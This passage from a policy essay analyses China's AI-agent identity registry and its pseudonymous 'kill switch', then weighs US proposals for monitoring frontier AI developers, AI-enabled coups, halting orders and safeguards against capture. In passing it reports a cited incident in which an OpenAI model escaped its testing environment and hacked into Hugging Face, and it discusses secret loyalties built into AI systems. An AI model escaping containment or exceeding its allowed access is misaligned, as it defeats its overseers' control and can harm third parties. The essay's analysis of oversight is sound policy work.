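In China's national system, the agent's address is public and the same everywhere, so all 190 pairs of Mei's 20 services could match their records. He et al. acknowledge that an agent that books one household's appointments reveals its owner through its activity, even if nobody traces it. Mei could divide her services among four agents with five each, leaving only 40 matching pairs (4 × 10). Businesses could not tell from the credentials that the four agents had the same owner, but SIC could, because it stores all four under R7. Using a different reference for each agent would prevent SIC from linking them this way, but would make it harder to trace or cut off all of one person's agents.

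Separate identifiers also have a drawback, because a service that catches a swindler cannot use his identifier to warn the other 19. It can still ban him if his identifier there never changes, as in the proposal for personhood credentials. He would then get one chance at each service instead of one for each of his agents.

Some systems that promise this kind of privacy do not fully deliver it. The EU is introducing digital identity wallets that let people choose what to reveal, and its law forbids issuers from tracking wallet use without the user's permission. He et al. point out that the current design repeats the same issuer signature each time someone shows a credential, so an issuer that obtained a service's records could recognise the person. *Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) addresses a similar weakness in traditional ways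 of authenticating agents, which can reveal an agent's location and link its sessions.

### How an optional credential could become necessary

No Chinese law yet requires owners to register their agents with the national system. He and colleagues say that the pressure to do so will grow with the number of services that demand proof. This is how Aadhaar became hard to refuse, but agents may reach that point sooner because a single errand often involves several services. An unregistered agent fails if any one of them turns it away. For an errand that needs five services, each equally likely to require registration independently of the others, the chances are:

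| Share of services that require registration | Errands an unregistered agent can finish |
|---|---|
| 10% | 59% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% |

When half of the services require registration, an unregistered agent is almost useless for errands that involve several services, although its owner can still use the other half herself. The effect is less severe if the services that require registration tend to appear in the same errands, such as those involving payments. It is worse if most errands depend on one payment company or app store that requires registration, because that company alone could make registration a practical necessity.

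The government could also require it. China's June standards are only guidance for now, but a market regulator official said the identity-code standards would become mandatory at a suitable time, according to Securities Times' *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯*. A mandatory standard might only set the format of the codes, or it might require every agent to have one. More than 50 companies were already testing the standards in June.

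Some people could not register even if they wanted to. He and colleagues note that anyone who fails the face check cannot link an agent, and that face-recognition systems make more errors for some groups of people than for others. For now, people who cannot link an agent can do their errands themselves. That will be harder if businesses close their phone lines and counters because most customers send agents.

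### An off switch for all of a person's agents

A revoked credential stops working at the next call that requires proof. In China's system, one entry against R7 could cut off all of Mei's agents at once, and the person making the entry would not need to know her name. He et al. call this a pseudonymous "kill switch". SIC has the technical means to use it alone, but its rules require a formal request from an authorised government agency. The rules do not yet specify which agencies may ask, whether Mei could appeal, or whether anyone would publish how often the switch is used.

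The power to ban people would also move from businesses to the state. A shop in this system can block one agent, but it cannot tell which other agents have the same owner, so only SIC can ban the owner. This protects Mei from platforms that might share a blacklist, but it also gives the government a blacklist that works at every service that demands proof.

Officials could probably also start from a person's name and find her agents. He and colleagues describe the trace only from agent to owner, but the same records should work in both directions. The ministry could look up Mei's reference number, SIC could list the agents linked to it, and each service could be ordered to supply its records of what those agents had done. If Mei had joined a protest, officials could see where her agents had shopped, travelled and booked appointments, then stop the agents by requesting that R7 be revoked.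 As with the red health codes, a few people could do this quietly, and Mei might notice only when her agents stopped working.

The effect today would be small, because few people rely on agents for anything they cannot do themselves. It would be much greater for someone who ran a business through agents or used them to manage their money.

### Victims of anonymous agents

The ticket buyers are a good reason to accept some of this risk. Watching agents, rating them and restricting what they can do may reduce harm, but He and colleagues argue that none of these gives a victim someone to sue. That requires a reliable way to trace the act to a legal person. They add that no major jurisdiction allows fully anonymous digital finance or contracts on a large scale, so the practical question is who can do that tracing and under what limits.

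China's system helps victims less than this argument suggests. The buyers could not find the swindler themselves and would have to persuade the authorities to trace him. He et al. defend this restriction because any route open to victims would also be open to the businesses the design is meant to keep out. But police who would act for 300 people might not do so for one person who lost $100.

A trace may also lead to the wrong person. The ministry checks each owner only once, and the owner can then link any number of agents. A swindler who paid a stranger $200 to pass the face check and then linked 1,000 agents would spend 20 cents per agent. The trace would correctly identify the stranger, who might have no money and know nothing about the tickets. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, like those that other real-name systems have produced.

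Some victims could get their money back without anyone being identified. The ticket site could hold each payment until the buyer got into the concert, or the company that runs the agents could leave a deposit. A $50,000 deposit would repay all 300 buyers and leave $20,000. Small owners might struggle to raise a deposit, so it would work best if the company paid it and charged each customer a little. No deposit would cover an attack that shut down a hospital, and in that case investigators would need a name. But a careful attacker would use an unregistered agent, or one registered to someone else.

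## When monitoring limits power, and which safeguards hold

Most of the systems described so far let an authority watch large numbers of ordinary people. Monitoring can also be a check on powerful institutions, as when an auditor reads a company's books or a Pflugerville resident reads the log of police searches. Many supporters of AI monitoring likewise want governments and independent inspectors to watch the few companies that build the most powerful models, and they regard leaving those companies alone as a risk in itself.

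### The argument for building

The case for building rests on four premises:

1. AI could cause harm so severe that punishing someone afterwards would be useless.
2. Preventing that harm requires monitoring.
3. AI developers that nobody monitors are themselves a concentration of power.
4. Governments put better limits on systems they design in calm times than on those they build in a panic.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for the first premise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly every ball so far has been useful, or both useful and harmful, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Making a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large industrial effort. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home, and concludes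 that civilisation would probably not have survived, because in any large population a few people would use one.

This shows that a black ball is possible, but not that AI is one. The incidents of 2026 don't show that either. In promoting a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their models, Rep. Lieu's office cites an OpenAI model that escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers can evidently lose control of a model, but this is far from causing mass deaths.

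Whether monitoring is worth building depends heavily on how severe the disaster it guards against would be. If monitoring cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, but brought a 2% yearly chance that someone would capture the system and use it for control, it would be worth building only if the disaster were more than four times as bad as the capture (2 ÷ 0.5). Someone who fears human extinction would accept that trade, but someone who mainly fears expensive cyberattacks probably would not.

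Bostrom considers how to stop a danger that anyone could create. He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software checks the recordings for signs of dangerous work. He does not recommend building this now, and he warns that it would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if its builders never intended to use it that way. He suggests reducing the risk by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate.

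Few advocates of AI monitoring want anything like this, because they think the most dangerous models will come from a few companies. But as better methods let smaller firms build equally capable models, the second premise becomes a reason to watch more and more people. Some protection needs no monitoring. For example, a hospital that repairs its software is safer from every attacker.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar support the third premise in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could replace them, a small group could seize power on its own. They describe three main dangers: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into systems others rely on, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities for a few people. Any of these could develop inside a company without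 the public noticing, and that is the best reason to inspect developers.

It also matters who inspects AI companies, because governments have police and armies and the companies don't. If inspection gave officials exclusive use of the best models, it would create one of the dangers it was meant to prevent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count heads of state among the people who might use AI to carry out a coup. They recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies and setting rules for how governments use AI.

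Events in June 2026 support the fourth premise. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and then released Fable 5, a version for the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, which in practice meant that Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects that officials were caught by surprise, relied on powers not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process, though he takes no side on whether the danger justified the restriction. Because expertise takes much longer than a few months to build, he wants the government to start building it before the next crisis.

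Canada's experience also supports preparing early, because judges could hold the government to a legal standard written long before the truck protests. But a careful law can lead to a careless one, as Sweden's 1973 exception for a few foreigners did. Congress is not especially calm now either, after a summer of AI incidents. The fourth premise therefore supports writing limits early more than it supports building the infrastructure early. Legislators can decide who may halt a model, on what evidence and for how long, before anyone has the means to do so.

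### Who is watched and who does the watching

Records of ten companies' training runs are much less dangerous than records of ten million people's movements, because nobody can use the company records to find a protester or a tenant's lodger, and the companies can afford to challenge misuse in court.

However, monitoring a few companies can affect millions of people. AI companies hold their customers' conversations and copies of some customers' passports, so an inspector entitled to see all of a company's records might see those too unless lawmakers explicitly excluded them. An order against a model also affects everyone who uses it, as the Fable 5 order did.

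The number of companies monitored can also grow. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, has an unusual safeguard against this. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the regulator may raise the bill's coverage thresholds by rule, and the summary lists no matching power to lower them. The bill's duties apply to developers who train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Annual audits apply only to those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and continuous outside assessment only to those that have spent at least $10 billion. If cheaper training made small developers dangerous, Congress would have to vote to include them, and until it did, a dangerous model from an efficient small firm could escape the rules.

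Who does the monitoring matters as much as who is monitored. An auditor who publishes findings lets journalists, rival companies and voters see what a developer is doing, while an agency that keeps its findings secret gains an advantage over both the developer and the public.

### Three bills in Congress

Demand for oversight of AI developers is strong, and some of it comes from their own employees. Rep. Whitesides's office cites a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Rep. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters wanted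 developers to have a guaranteed way to shut down their models.

By early December, Congress had three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
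|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Who evaluates developers or models | Licensed independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Advanced models need approval before release | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

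A government with the power to approve models could misuse it without refusing any. Officials might clear a friendly company's model in two weeks and take three months over its rival's. Each question they asked the rival could be reasonable, and the rival would have no refusal to appeal. A deadline after which a model counts as approved would prevent this, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the evaluators were slow.

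Limits on growth can favour whoever is ahead. Suppose a regulator lets each developer improve its models by at most 20% a year. If the leader scores 100 on some test, a competitor scores 50, and both improve at the limit, their scores after three years would be about 173 and 86. The competitor could never overtake, however good its ideas, so the leader would have a commercial reason to support the rule. Such a limit might still be wise if very rapid progress were dangerous.

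Critics of a government are safest when the law defines danger narrowly. The July FRONTIER bill counts only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving specific conduct such as helping to make a biological weapon. Officials could not honestly apply that definition to a model that made fun of the president. But under the same bill, outside assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test is much looser because people disagree about what counts as a benefit.

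### The powers officials already use

These bills should be compared with what the government can do without them. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes an administration that opposes AI regulation but shapes the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

In June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. A group led by the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, was to design it, and developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The White House has kept the framework secret, and in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could still not establish which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has since told developers to hire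 external safety auditors by 31 December.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that before the order was signed, people worried a voluntary review could become licensing. According to Just Security, courts would immediately block compulsory licensing that had no basis in a statute, but they would have much less to block in a voluntary arrangement. A developer that remembers Fable 5 may think it unwise to refuse to take part, yet officials can say they have forced nobody, as India's identity authority said about Aadhaar.

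Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this approach. That would make the power more permanent but also easier to challenge, because a company can sue when officials break a published rule. A law that added new powers but left the informal ones in place would be worse than either. The July FRONTIER bill addresses this by making its emergency orders the only way federal officials may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

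### Seven safeguards

Each safeguard below blocks a particular step by which monitoring becomes control. Each has worked in some places and fallen short in others.

| Safeguard | Step it blocks | Where it held | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not collecting | New uses | Germany's official Covid app, which had no guest list for police to request | The Netherlands in 1941, where the occupiers ordered Jews to register |
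| Early deletion | Change of hands | Britain's identity register, which officials destroyed in 2011 | Real-name rules in South Korea, where hackers took users' details first |
| Split custody | Change of hands | Apple and Google's system, which kept contact records on users' phones | China's agent scheme, in which one state can compel both agencies |
| Court orders | New uses, exclusion | The West German census of 1983 | Canada's account freezes, which ended long before the first ruling |
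| Independent oversight | New uses | Norway's first Covid app | San Diego, whose council took three years to reject its cameras |
| Sunset clauses | New uses, change of hands | Australia's Covid app | The Patriot Act, most of whose temporary measures became permanent |
| A workable way to refuse | Loss of choice | Andhra Pradesh, which kept paying people without a card | Aadhaar and India's cooking gas subsidy |

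Not collecting data protects people best, because there is nothing to search, steal or inherit. A new ruler can still start collecting, but that takes time and people can see it happening. In the Netherlands, about eight months passed between the German invasion and the order for Jews to register. The drawback is that investigators sometimes lack evidence they need.

Deletion limits what a new ruler learns about the past. If a system keeps two weeks of people's movements, a government that stops the deletions on its first day in power gets only those two weeks. If it keeps four years, the government gets four years of meetings and visits that people made when they had no reason to be careful.

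However, records of who used a monitoring system should not be deleted early. Someone who wants to prove that a police officer misused plate readers needs the search log, perhaps years later. A town could delete the plate records after two weeks and keep the log of who searched them for ten years.

Split custody protects data from thieves and curious employees. He and colleagues claim that China's scheme has a further benefit, because a government that compels both agencies leaves a procedural record in two places. This helps only if someone outside the government can read the record. Apple and Google's design was much stronger because the user was the second holder of the data.

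American officials could divide decision-making as well as data. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, should supply technical methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. An official who wanted to punish a company would then have to persuade scientists who had nothing to gain from a ban. But the split would restrain a cabinet secretary more than the president, because CAISI and the Commerce Secretary both answer to the president.

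### When a judge should decide

Courts have protected people best when they ruled early, as they did over the West German census. For AI models, people disagree over whether a judge should rule before or after a model is halted. The July FRONTIER bill lets the Commerce Secretary act first. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Congress receives a copy of every order.

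Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require a judge's decision before a model could be halted. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that this arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and thinks the draft reflects the company's business interests.

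Letting the Secretary act before a hearing is safer if a model could do great damage within days, provided the hearing also comes within days. Lawmakers have a constitutional reason to include a hearing, since *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis, finds that requiring government approval may raise questions of procedural due process. However, officials may treat renewal as a formality, as presidents have with national emergencies.

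Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders almost at once, while most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. During that time, the Secretary could therefore halt models before most of the system for evaluating them was in place.

### Who pays the auditor

Independent oversight fails when the overseer depends on someone with a stake in the result. Bullock describes this problem in an Illinois law under which AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors who want business will compete to cause the least trouble, and only the distant prospect of a lawsuit will discourage companies from hiring the most lenient one.

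The July FRONTIER bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license auditors of AI companies, and would require Congress's audit office to report each year on whether those auditors are independent of the AI industry. They would also need independence from the Under Secretary, because an auditor who fears losing a licence may find risks in whichever company the administration dislikes. Lawmakers could let auditors appeal to a court if they lose their licence.

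The SAFE AI Act would avoid commercial pressure by using government evaluators, but this would concentrate more power in the executive branch. Having government and independent evaluators test the same model and publish their disagreements might work better than using either alone.

### What an expiry date is worth

The longer a system lasts, the more likely it is that someone captures it. If the chance of capture is 2% a year, the chance that someone captures the system within *n* years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

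| Years the system lasts | Chance of capture |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |

Closing a system after three years instead of 30 therefore cuts the risk of capture from 45% to 6%. But legislators often renew systems that were meant to expire. If a system comes up for renewal every three years and has an 80% chance of passing each time, the risk over 30 years is about 22%. That is about half the risk of a permanent system, but far more than the 6% voters might think they were promised. If legislators always renew the system, the risk stays at 45%.

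The 2% is an assumption, and the real risk would vary from year to year. It would probably be highest in a crisis, when legislators are also most willing to renew the law, so 22% may be too low. An expiry date has to cover the records as well as the legal power. If the law lapses but the database remains, a later government needs only a new law to use it.

Closing a system can also leave people unprotected. If monitoring prevents a serious danger that lasts for 30 years, a country that shuts it down after three years loses 27 years of protection. Expiry dates work best for temporary problems such as epidemics. For a lasting danger, legislators could instead make renewal depend on published evidence that the system has worked.

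### Who should be able to refuse

A right to refuse protects people in a population register, but it would defeat the purpose of monitoring dangerous AI developers, because those most in need of inspection might be the most likely to opt out. Developers instead need a fair way to contest decisions.

Customers who do not want to show a passport to an AI company, by contrast, should be able to use another service at a small extra cost, as refusers could in the seven-services example when providers had to accept other documents. Developers could still be inspected strictly, since testing whether a model can help make a weapon does not require its users' names.

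### What binds a hostile successor

Courts, auditors, expiry dates and the right to refuse all depend on a government that obeys the law. A ruler who no longer obeys it can ignore a judgment, replace the auditors, cancel an expiry date by decree and arrest people who refuse. An occupier could overrule any safeguard the Dutch register had.

Safeguards that remove the data can hold under a successor, who cannot search records that nobody collected or that officials have destroyed. A court order cannot produce those records either. Split custody can also hold if one part is somewhere the successor cannot reach, such as another country. An expiry date helps if the system closed and officials destroyed the records before the successor arrived.

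Legal safeguards remain useful alongside these stronger ones. Much of the misuse in recent cases came from officials who still had to answer to someone, such as those in Henan. Laws, logs and judges can restrain such officials, and can also slow down a leader who is only beginning to break the rules, which may matter if an election is a year away.

Deleting data does little to limit the power to halt AI models, because a hostile government needs no records to order a company to switch off the AI tools its critics use. That power is harder to abuse when more people have to cooperate. If the order goes to a company, its managers and engineers can refuse, delay or tell the press, just as soldiers can refuse to join a coup. If officials can halt the chips remotely, they need hardly anyone's help. A country could therefore give its government the legal power to halt a dangerous model but leave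 the shutdown itself to people who can refuse.
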